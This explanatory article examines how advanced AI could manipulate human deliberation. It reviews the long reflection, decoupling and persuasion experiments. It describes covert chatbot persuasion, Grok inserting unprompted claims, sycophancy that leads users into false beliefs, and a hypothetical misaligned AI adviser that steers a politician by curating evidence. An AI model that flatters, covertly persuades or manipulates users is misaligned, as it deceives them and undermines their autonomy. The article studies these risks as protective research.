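# Protecting human deliberation from manipulation during the transition to advanced AI

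## What deliberation is and why advanced AI threatens it

Protecting human deliberation is a problem in AI safety and governance. People may need years to work out what they want the future to be, and during that time AI systems may write much of what they read, answer their questions and argue for whoever operates the systems. If those systems steer people's thinking, humanity could commit itself to a future that hardly anyone would have chosen while thinking clearly. Experimenters have begun to measure how much AI can change opinions, but nearly everything written about the larger problem consists of arguments by philosophers and AI researchers about conditions that nobody has yet experienced.

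Deliberation is thinking and talking, alone or with others, to work out what is true and what one wants. A couple deliberate when they spend a winter deciding whether to have a child. They read, question friends who are parents, argue, and may discover that they have different ideas of a good life. Competition is the struggle for wealth, power or influence, including attempts to win people over regardless of truth. Bakeries compete when they undercut each other's prices, and political candidates compete when they run advertisements to win votes, whether or not the advertisements are accurate. In ordinary life, competition can interfere with deliberation. If the couple give up on having a child because one of them must take a job with longer hours to keep up with the rent, their decision is the result of economic pressure rather than of working out what they want. Advanced AI could make such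 cases far more common, because it speeds up the struggle for wealth and power and gives competitors an easy way to influence what everyone else thinks.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for making room for deliberation is the long reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe, settles its values before taking irreversible steps. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord popularized the idea, which MacAskill described in the interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then perhaps ten billion people would debate what is of value for ten thousand years, while holding off from settling other stars or building civilization in any one direction. MacAskill's reason was the record of moral error. Aristotle spent much of his life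 on ethics and still defended slavery, and people today probably hold views that are just as bad without noticing. MacAskill compared the long reflection to choosing a career, which most people think over before committing. Ten thousand years is one part in a hundred thousand of a billion-year future, equivalent to about seven hours in a life of eighty years.

In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord makes the long reflection the second of three stages, as quoted in the forum post *what is existential security*. Humanity first reaches a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflects, then sets about achieving its potential. In passages that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, Ord guesses that the reflection would take centuries, compares it to the Renaissance, and expects ordinary life and most kinds of progress to continue.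 Only steps that could permanently fix large parts of the future would have to wait. Ord's suggested rule is to minimize lock-in, meaning any state in which a view or arrangement can no longer be revised.

The proposed timescale has since shrunk. MacAskill, writing for the research group Forethought, now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal. *Viatopia* (2026) describes that goal as an intermediate state from which society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. A footnote to the newsletter edition, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, adds that superintelligent AI could do so much thinking that the reflection need not take long in calendar time. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay defending the idea, argues that AI-assisted thought could achieve more in a few years than unaided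 humans could in a thousand.

The shorter the reflection, the more of it AI systems carry out, and the more its result depends on whether people can trust the arguments those systems give them. MacAskill anticipated part of this problem in a podcast interview that MichaelA also quotes, where he called it reckless to tell AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it. In his view, they should produce arguments and leave the judgment to people. But whoever chooses which arguments people hear already has a good deal of power over what those people decide.

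It is also unclear how humanity would reach such a calm period. Lukas Gloor, in an article excerpted in the same collection, objected that if careful, well-meaning people end up in control with time to spare, most bad futures have already been avoided. The futures to worry about are those in which events pass a point of no return before anyone has reflected. When the interviewer Arden Koehler asked whether the reflection might turn into politics, with its tribalism, Ord conceded that present political discourse is very poor. Reflection would need discussion that moves toward the truth and produces conclusions people might still accept in a thousand years, regardless of who holds power now.

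### The decoupling argument

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), asked what people could do about the same difficulty while the struggle for power is still going on. In a 2021 essay, he argued that competition and deliberation change people in different ways. Competition rewards those who can win a fight, who hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and who adopt whatever ideology spreads best. Deliberation lets people become who they want to be, hand a decision to an AI only when they trust its judgment above their own, and hold views because they believe them.

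Christiano imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who might be the heads of two firms or two states. They could pause their competition until they have worked out what they want and settled their differences. Alice could still gain strength during a ceasefire by building factories, so the pause would also have to cover any economic development that could give either of them an edge later. Christiano thought this idea too uncertain to rely on, though he did not dismiss it.

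The alternative is decoupling, which means making the outcome of deliberation independent of who is winning the competition around it. Alice and Bob go on competing, but what they conclude about the good life, or about how to share the future, should be the same whichever of them is ahead. (A pause is the special case in which the deliberation finishes before the competition starts.) Without AI they can manage this only in part. They could compete first and deliberate later, but twenty years of rivalry would shape the people who eventually did the deliberating.

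AI could change this if it were intent-aligned. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defined an AI system as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compared it to a human assistant who buys apples because he believes the boss likes them. The assistant is aligned even if the boss prefers oranges. The definition concerns motive, so an aligned system can still be ignorant or mistaken.

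With such a system, Alice doesn't have to compete herself. Her AI earns money, defends her and, if necessary, fights for her while she thinks about what she wants. Once she knows, she tells it how to use the influence it has gathered. Before long, her own efforts would add so little to her AI's that she would lose nothing by staying out of the competition.

The plan depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that Alice's AI could do on her behalf whatever a rival AI could do to gain influence. If that holds and she starts with a tenth of the world's resources, she should finish with roughly a tenth, however long she takes to decide how to use them. If it fails because AI systems that pursue their own ends compete better than systems that serve people, then the way to win is to build AI that pursues its own ends. The future would then be shaped by whatever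 goals the most capable systems happened to have instead of by human values.

Christiano imagined the protected thinking as fairly ordinary. People would talk, refine their norms and raise children who do the same, over ten years or more and perhaps a generation. In the discussion after the essay, he conceded that this much time might be unrealistic. He also acknowledged that decoupling would take away some people's present advantages and weaken a check that competition places on bad reasoning.

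### Why persuasion belongs to both

Alice can leave her factories and defences to an AI, but not all her conversations, because talking to other people is part of how she thinks. Bob knows things she doesn't, and the best case for a view usually comes from someone who holds it. When she and Bob want incompatible things, they will have to talk to reach a settlement. Long isolation is also bad for people's sanity.

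In any of those conversations, Bob can choose which facts to mention, word a true statement so that she draws a false conclusion, or play on her fears. This is manipulation, which is influence chosen for the conclusion it produces and exerted by methods the target would reject if they understood them. To an observer, it can look exactly like help. A friend who urges the couple to have a child may be sharing what they learned from experience, or may want other tired parents for company, and might use the same words in either case.

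AI makes the problem worse because it can choose messages by their predicted effect on the reader. Bob's AI could draft a thousand friendly letters about ethics, predict how Alice would respond to each, and send the one that would move her furthest towards Bob's view. An honest correspondent might have written any of these letters. The harm comes from selecting letters this way over months, and Alice never sees the ones that Bob's AI discarded.

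Even the possibility of manipulation gives Alice and Bob each a reason to become cleverer sooner, either to manipulate the other or to avoid being manipulated. One quick way to do that is to delegate more to AI systems that they do not fully trust. Decoupling was supposed to remove this pressure to hurry. Alice may also sensibly stop listening to Bob if she cannot tell whether he is arguing in good faith. Small groups whose members trust one another could keep deliberating, but outsiders would have no reason to believe their conclusions.

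Christiano credited much of this worry to the writer Wei Dai and had no clean answer to it. Alice and Bob might deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time. But they would then learn nothing from each other, and when they met again neither could be sure that the other had not spent that time preparing to win. Or they might agree early on to give up certain kinds of manipulation, but then they would have to say what counts as manipulation. Christiano expected the result to be messy and doubted that anyone could separate deliberation from competition completely.

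Even perfectly honest rivals would have trouble deliberating, because deliberation includes bargaining, and bargains depend on power. While neither Alice nor Bob knows who will come out ahead, both would gladly promise to treat the loser decently. But their AI systems compete much faster than the two of them can negotiate, so by the time they have a draft agreement, one of them may be far stronger and have much less reason to sign.

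Estimates of how much is at stake are guesses made without data. Christiano guessed that humanity would lose about a tenth of the future's potential value to failures of deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another tenth to failures that are harder to avoid. Dai put the total above half. They disagreed mainly about whether people recover from bad ideas given enough time. Christiano's main fear was that AI would let people lock in a bad idea before they recovered from it.

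### Why intent alignment leaves the problem open

If an AI does what its user wants, then anyone who can change what the user wants can redirect the AI without tampering with it. Suppose a retired man has an assistant that pays his bills. A swindler befriends him over several months, and he asks the assistant to transfer his savings. If the assistant complies, it does what he wants but also carries out the swindler's plan. The same can happen on a larger scale. If a user named Alice has an AI that guards a tenth of the world's resources, and no rival can take them by force, changing her opinions becomes the easiest way to get them.

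Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment deliberately excludes this problem. It covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, which he treated as separate from figuring out what the right thing is. An aligned system may therefore still make moral and psychological errors. Christiano also thought "what H wants", where H is the human operator, was even harder to define than "trying".

Alice surely wants not to be manipulated, so an assistant that tries to do what she wants has reason to warn her. An aligned assistant is also supposed to find out what its user prefers, and to ask when the matter is important enough. A good assistant could do a lot against a false factual claim or a threat. But if Alice is presented with a skilful argument about what is good, the assistant would have to judge whether the argument brings her closer to her considered view or leads her away from it. The standard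 might be idealized deliberation, the process she would trust to reach her considered judgment, free of error and interference. Nobody has described such a process precisely enough for a machine to apply. If the situation is strange enough, Alice may not have a settled intention for the assistant to discover, and it can only hand the question back to her while someone is still trying to manipulate her.

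The assistant could also do the damage without any hostile party. If a user asks in good faith for help with a moral question, the assistant might give an argument that is wrong but very convincing.

Alignment is still useful, since an AI that works against its user can hardly protect the user's thinking. In an exchange under the heading *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* (about a method for getting AI systems to report what they know), Christiano said he hoped AI would give people "time/space/safety to figure out what they want". He added that alignment is no substitute for people deciding this themselves, and that every proposal he had seen for AI to replace moral deliberation looked really bad to him.

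### Three methods and their costs

Proposals for protecting that time and space use three broad methods. The first is a sanctuary, a place where people deliberate while physically cut off from AI systems and outside messages. The second is a controlled information environment, where people stay where they are and a filter blocks, explains or ranks messages before they see them. The third uses simulated deliberators, which are computer models of people, possibly given more time or better conditions, whose conclusions replace those of the actual people.

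Each method offers some security against manipulation, but each can have drawbacks. A method can lose legitimacy if outsiders see no reason to accept the conclusions of a secluded group, a filtered public or a computer. It can also bring abrupt change, since taking people out of familiar surroundings may alter their judgment before they begin to deliberate.

It can also allow drift, a gradual change in a group's values or standards of reasoning that nobody chose and that didn't happen for good reasons. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this worry with MacAskill, suggesting that if past moral progress was a random walk that happened to go well, a thousand years of reflection might only move humanity back towards the average. MacAskill answered that moral change is not in general a random walk, because many forces influence what people believe. His answer is less reassuring for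 people in isolation, because some of those forces, such as pressure from rivals who reason better, plainly would not act on them.

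## How strongly AI can move people's views

How much protection is justified depends on how far AI can change what people believe and value. An influence as weak as television advertising would not justify building a sanctuary. Researchers have measured AI persuasion in conversations with thousands of people and searched records of ordinary chatbot use for signs of harm. A single conversation in which the AI openly tries to persuade can shift opinions a lot for a short time, while hidden persuasion has so far had little effect.

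### Where the influence comes from

Harmful influence can reach a person in four ways. A hostile AI system may mislead people in pursuit of goals its makers never intended. A person, company or state may use an obedient AI to persuade others. Someone may unknowingly pass on an AI's message, as when a colleague repeats an argument from a briefing that an AI wrote. An AI that is trying to help may accidentally distort its user's values.

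Wei Dai drew attention to the last two in 2018. If any acquaintance might be repeating words that an AI chose, a person who wanted to be safe would have to avoid other people as well as machines. Dai thought this would badly damage the person's moral development.

The worry about accidents came from a known weakness of machine learning. An image classifier that reliably recognizes buses may fail on an adversarial example, an image in which someone has altered a few pixels in a way no human would notice. Dai suspected that human values have similar weak points, working tolerably in familiar situations but giving almost random answers elsewhere. A helpful AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or invent entertainments far more addictive than today's video games. An AI that searches for whatever its user likes best is in effect also searching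 for inputs that make the user's judgment fail.

Another AI researcher objected that people can reason explicitly as well as react intuitively, and that explicit reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but said that both can go wrong in the same direction. Dai suggested Nazism and cults as cases in which human persuaders had already overcome both without AI.

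Dai also thought the attacker had an advantage. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error, because it is easy to check whether the target now holds the desired view. A defending AI has no simple test like this, because nobody knows exactly how to tell manipulation from useful discussion. People with simple goals also have an advantage over people whose values are complex and uncertain. A man who cares only about the glory of his god can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind. Someone still working out what matters can't do that, because she may need to learn from some of those messages.

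### Open persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled persuaders who had strong reasons to try. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 15 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

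The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed people's views more than every group of human persuaders did. The table shows how much each group changed agreement on average, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved people.

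| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

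The AI's lead came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. That limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, those that made more claims changed more minds.

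Whether the claims were true mattered much less. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. People responded to what looked like evidence, as someone deliberating should, but they could not tell good evidence from bad. AI systems can therefore use the same skill to correct false beliefs or to instil them. They have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that they can also talk people into such theories when told to.

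The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After the chat, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg's team surveyed people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the first.

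### Covert persuasion

Participants in persuasion experiments agree to discuss whatever topic the researchers choose. In everyday life, people mostly ask chatbots about other things, and they notice if a chatbot keeps changing the subject. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and journalists soon noticed. A company that wanted to influence its users would presumably make its attempts harder to detect.

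Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

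Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by about 21 points.

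One reason was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. But those who did see an argument moved only about 0.07 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest. A passing remark may be too short to change anyone's mind. The chatbot's sentences about basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

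Timing also accounts for some of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward, whereas someone in the covert group might have last seen an argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to argue within a day of that survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the average. These people were not randomly selected, so the figure is only suggestive.

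Even this mild campaign had a drawback for whoever might run it, because users in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. But a determined company could do more than Velez and colleagues, who gave the model restrained instructions and didn't train it to persuade. On the other hand, they tested only one issue, which few Americans feel strongly about, and that probably made persuasion easier.

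The result is reassuring about ordinary chatbot use, but less so about deliberation. Basic income seldom comes up when someone wants help planning a holiday. But a person trying to decide what the future should be like would raise important questions every day and discuss them at length. The chatbot would not need to steer the conversation toward them, so these conversations would be much more like the open one that moved people ten times as far.

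### Distortion in ordinary use

Accidental distortion needs a different kind of study, because nobody instructs the AI to persuade. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support clearing a forest might come to believe that it is only scrubland, feel pressured to rank jobs above wildlife, or let the AI write a public comment that misstates her position.

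Another AI model rated each conversation, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against human ones. Anthropic, which employs several of the researchers, reported severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Milder cases of each type occurred in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

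These figures mostly count risky conversations, since one can rarely tell from a transcript what the user would have thought otherwise. The researchers found signs in about 1 in 2,000 conversations that the user had acted on false beliefs. They found no confirmed cases of distorted values in the main sample, but such cases would be the hardest to see because someone whose values have changed may have no reason to complain.

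In most of the worrying conversations, the AI was responding to users' requests rather than pushing them towards a view. People asked it whether they were good, whether a partner was "toxic", or what to write to a family member, and it told them. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average, although ratings fell when users seemed to have sent a message or made a judgment they regretted. People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. This casts some doubt on the hope, expressed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), that competition between AI companies would favour honest models because users prefer them.

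The most common route to false beliefs was sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter their users. Experiments suggest that it can also change how people treat one another. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who consulted a flattering AI about a personal conflict were less willing to repair the relationship than people who consulted a non-flattering one. Their willingness was 28% lower when they read a hypothetical exchange and 10% lower when they chatted live. This may be because the flattering AI seldom asked them to consider the other person's side.

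A flattering chatbot can mislead people by telling them only true things. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) showed this by simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user starts out undecided about a question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and states a tentative opinion in each round. The chatbot sees two pieces of news and reports one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away, so a user who trusts the chatbot should change her odds by a factor of 1.5 after each report. A dozen more misleading reports than accurate ones would make her 99% sure of something false.

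In a simulation of users who reason carefully, an impartial chatbot almost never leaves a user convinced of a falsehood. A flattering chatbot selects whatever supports the opinion the user just stated, which makes her more likely to state it again. If it flatters in every round and can invent news, half of the simulated users end up convinced of the falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to true reports makes this less common but doesn't prevent it, and the same is true of warning users that it may be flattering them. The simulation therefore shows that careful reasoning is not a complete defence. It doesn't measure how often real people are harmed, because it leaves out friends, newspapers and everything else that might correct them.

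The two main studies of real people fit this account. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule behind sequences of numbers. Among 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by 5.4 points over three rounds, apparently because they saw too few examples that conflicted with their guesses. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Because the researchers chose people who had already come to harm, the study can't show how common such cases are or whether flattery caused them.

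### Years of exposure and stronger systems

Protected deliberation might take years, and the longest of these experiments exposed people to persuasion for eight weeks. The fading that Hackenburg's team found may give little comfort over a longer period. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, points out that a persuader does not need to change someone's mind permanently if the person trusts the AI above other sources and comes back before the effect wears off. Velez and colleagues saw a hint of how this could work when they paid people to talk about social media with a chatbot instructed to speak well of social media. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that change remained three weeks later.

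Barnes also argued that a stranger should not be able to change anyone's important beliefs in a short conversation, because humans evolved among other humans who tried to manipulate them. Friends and spouses can have more influence because they have much more time and have earned trust. Barnes therefore thought that an AI companion might influence its user about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does, even without superhuman skill. A company could provide such companions to millions of people and decide what opinions they express.

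Stronger systems might also gain trust by giving good advice. A forum essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that a persuasive AI would be more like the best adviser someone has ever had than the salesman people tend to picture. In its example, a politician's AI has been right about many surprising things, including a bill that cost $40 million after she ignored the AI's warning. Over the next month, the AI suggests that her most experienced aide is working against her. Her chief of staff has noticed the aide's absences, a think tank has published unflattering charts about his advice, and voters are sending angry letters. The AI wrote or selected much of this material, and when she asks for the case on the other side, it gives her the weakest arguments available. Because it has been right so often, she has no particular reason to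 doubt this claim.

The essay offers no data, and its scenario assumes that the AI is hostile, that rival systems do not expose it, and that nobody has taken precautions. It is uncertain whether more capable models would be much more persuasive in a single conversation. An earlier experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite found that each tenfold increase in model size made written messages more persuasive by about the same small amount. But the adviser's power in the scenario comes from being right about other things and from controlling what the politician reads, and experiments using fifteen-minute chats with a stranger don't measure either of those.

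The experiments also provide little evidence about the kind of views that a long deliberation would have to settle. British policies and basic income are narrow questions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI changed people's stance on moral issues, but a change in one moral opinion is much smaller than a change in what a person thinks makes a life good. The participants faced the AI alone, and someone with her own AI to check claims might be much harder to persuade. Even a short lesson about AI persuasion seems to help people resist it.

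### Becoming too stubborn

People could also respond to persuasive AI by refusing to be persuaded of anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this among the dangers of rapid AI progress. If people know that an AI can argue well for any view, they may stop listening to arguments, much as people who know about faked video can dismiss real footage.

Such a response would be partly reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled advocate can make a convincing case for 80% of true claims and only 20% of false ones. Hearing a convincing case then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four. If an AI can make a convincing case for 99% of true claims and 90% of false ones, hearing one raises the odds by only a tenth. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, which weakens the evidence for a belief without providing evidence against it. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper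 in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that if AI became far more persuasive than humans without also becoming reliably truthful, undercutting defeat would spread to nearly everything people believe on the strength of arguments.

A society that stopped listening to clever arguments for fear of manipulation would lose a good deal. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for at least two months. People who had stopped listening would get no such benefit. Barnes worried that parents, afraid of manipulation by somebody else's AI, would let their children see only material that matched the family's ideology, until society broke up into groups that could no longer reason together. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most that people would dismiss new ideas that ought to change everyone's plans.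 AI research might produce discoveries as unsettling as evolution once was, and a distrustful public could ignore them while making irreversible decisions.

There is little sign yet that people discount arguments because they come from an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. But the people in these experiments had little to lose by listening, and they had not spent years among AI systems that could make a good case for anything.

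## Telling manipulation from honest influence

People who stop listening to persuasive arguments will miss the good ones, so any protection short of complete isolation needs a test for what to keep out. The wording of a message often doesn't show whether it is manipulative, because a letter that a manipulator's AI picked from a thousand drafts might match an honest friend's letter word for word. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation, and AI researchers have looked for tests that a machine could apply without a full definition. Nearly all of this work consists of arguments and mathematical models, and each proposed test fails in some cases.

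### Definitions of manipulation

Most definitions treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, according to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits few real manipulators. It fits an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes people buy cola without their noticing it, but a candidate who quotes the Bible so that religious voters will think he shares their faith relies on them to draw that inference. In a popular refinement, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that the target could not easily become aware of. This definition covers the chatbot with secret instructions in the basic income experiment but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation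 would include nagging and guilt trips, but also graphic health warnings and dressing up for a job interview.

On the trickery view, a manipulator puts the target in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous without cause. The view also covers true statements worded to mislead. But a teenager can nag for a phone without deceiving anyone. Nagging fits better with the view that manipulation is pressure that is stronger than rational persuasion but weaker than coercion. A standard example is a doctor who lets a patient see that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. But the pressure view doesn't explain why what Iago does is manipulation.

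Manipulation can take the form of trickery or pressure, and the philosopher Robert Noggle argues that both work through a mistake. The victim of a trick adopts a faulty belief or feeling, and the victim of pressure gives in against her own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher, thinks manipulation has no exact definition, only a group of features that an influence can have to a greater or lesser degree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation and argues that an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

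The rough definition used so far is good enough for protecting deliberation. Its first half, about influence chosen for the conclusion it produces, resembles the philosopher Michael Klenk's proposal that a manipulator chooses a method without caring whether it shows the target any reasons. An AI that ranks drafts only by their predicted effect on the reader fits this description whatever the drafts contain, and we don't have to decide whether the AI has intentions. The second half, about methods the target would reject, keeps the definition from including good teachers. A teacher may also choose the explanation most likely to convince a pupil, but the pupil would not mind finding out how the teacher chose it.

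Researchers who test AI models use their own working definitions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately undermines honesty, transparency and the target's autonomy. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which covers how to predict belief changes caused by manipulative chatbot conversations, distinguishes a chatbot's stated purpose, such as helping, from a hidden one, such as selling an upgrade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

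The disagreement affects measurements too. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared eight ways of scoring models' persuasiveness. The methods that tested rational persuasion ranked the models in similar orders, while those that tested manipulation produced rankings that differed from these and from one another. Much of this variation arose because some of the more capable models refused some of the manipulative tasks. When the researchers counted only the attempts in which a model argued as asked, a test of arguing for false claims ranked the models much as the rational tests did. Eight methods are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that arguing for a falsehood may take much the same ability as arguing for a truth. If so, defenders cannot expect to recognize manipulation by a distinctive style of argument.

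Asking what the target would reject is also problematic, because the answer may depend on when one asks. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that an AI might change its users' views about what counts as manipulation. Users might then sincerely approve of covert influence that they would once have resented.

### When the AI can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this question mathematically. In the usual model of AI decision-making, a fixed reward function scores each action the system takes. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function, so the same person may score the same action differently before and after the AI has influenced her.

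In the model, an AI system influences a person if following its policy makes any sequence of the person's cognitive states more or less likely than it would be if the system never acted. This definition does not separate good influence from bad, so a good tutor would also count as influencing a student.

The difficulty is choosing which version of the person should judge. In one example, a recommender system can show a user conspiracy videos that will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the idea at first and scores the first video at minus 100. Once converted, he scores each further video at plus 100. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at the time is 100 points down after one video, even after two, and ahead from the third onward, so it converts him. If only his final opinion counts, the system comes out ahead after the first video.

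Letting his initial opinion decide could lock him into it. The rule seems safer, and in this case the system would leave him alone, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would push him back whenever he began to doubt. Retraining the system on his current views would not necessarily help, because he would ask for more of the same.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either risked rewarding undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be useful. The most careful one requires what they call unambiguous desirability. Every version of the person that the AI could bring about must consider the AI's policy at least as good as inaction:

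EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ is the total reward the person would expect when in cognitive state θ. In the conspiracy example, only inaction passes, because the unconverted user objects to any video. In deliberation, such a rule would give people's most stubborn possible selves a veto and block a good deal of moral progress, since people sometimes come to hold views that their earlier selves would have hated.

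Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree that following this criterion would often mean doing nothing, and they regard some influence on preferences as unavoidable. They would have the AI pursue the person's wellbeing, but limit how far and how fast it could shift her preferences and require that she endorse the whole process in retrospect. The endorsement requirement is weak by itself, because the converted conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion. Much then depends on the limits on size and speed, which would slow good arguments as much as bad ones. The proposal is a sketch, and its quantities would be hard to measure.

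Carroll and colleagues noticed that influence that seems objectionable in one example may seem welcome if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. A record of how far someone's views moved, and in which direction, therefore can't always show whether the influence was legitimate. Judging that also requires some idea of what the person would have concluded through good deliberation.

### The parity argument

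In 2021, Paul Christiano and Wei Dai argued online about whether a defending AI could use that standard without being able to define it. Dai described an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopts some ideology and starts spreading it. Dai asked how Christiano's own AI would distinguish this from ordinary conversation about morality, and guessed that it might learn what an uncorrupted acquaintance would naturally say and flag anything unusual.

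Christiano thought the AI should look at what a message would do to its reader instead of trying to judge the sender. An attacker who writes many messages and sends the most effective one has to predict their effects. The defender can make the same predictions if there is parity, meaning that the defender's AI can foresee the effects of a message as well as the attacker's AI can.

Christiano illustrated the idea with a simple model that has three quantities:

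- X is the judgment a person would reach after idealized deliberation.
- X' is the judgment she actually reaches, in a world where other people send her messages.
- X'' is her AI's best estimate of X after it has seen X'.

The AI acts on X''. An attacker sends a message designed to distort X', in the hope that X'' will follow.

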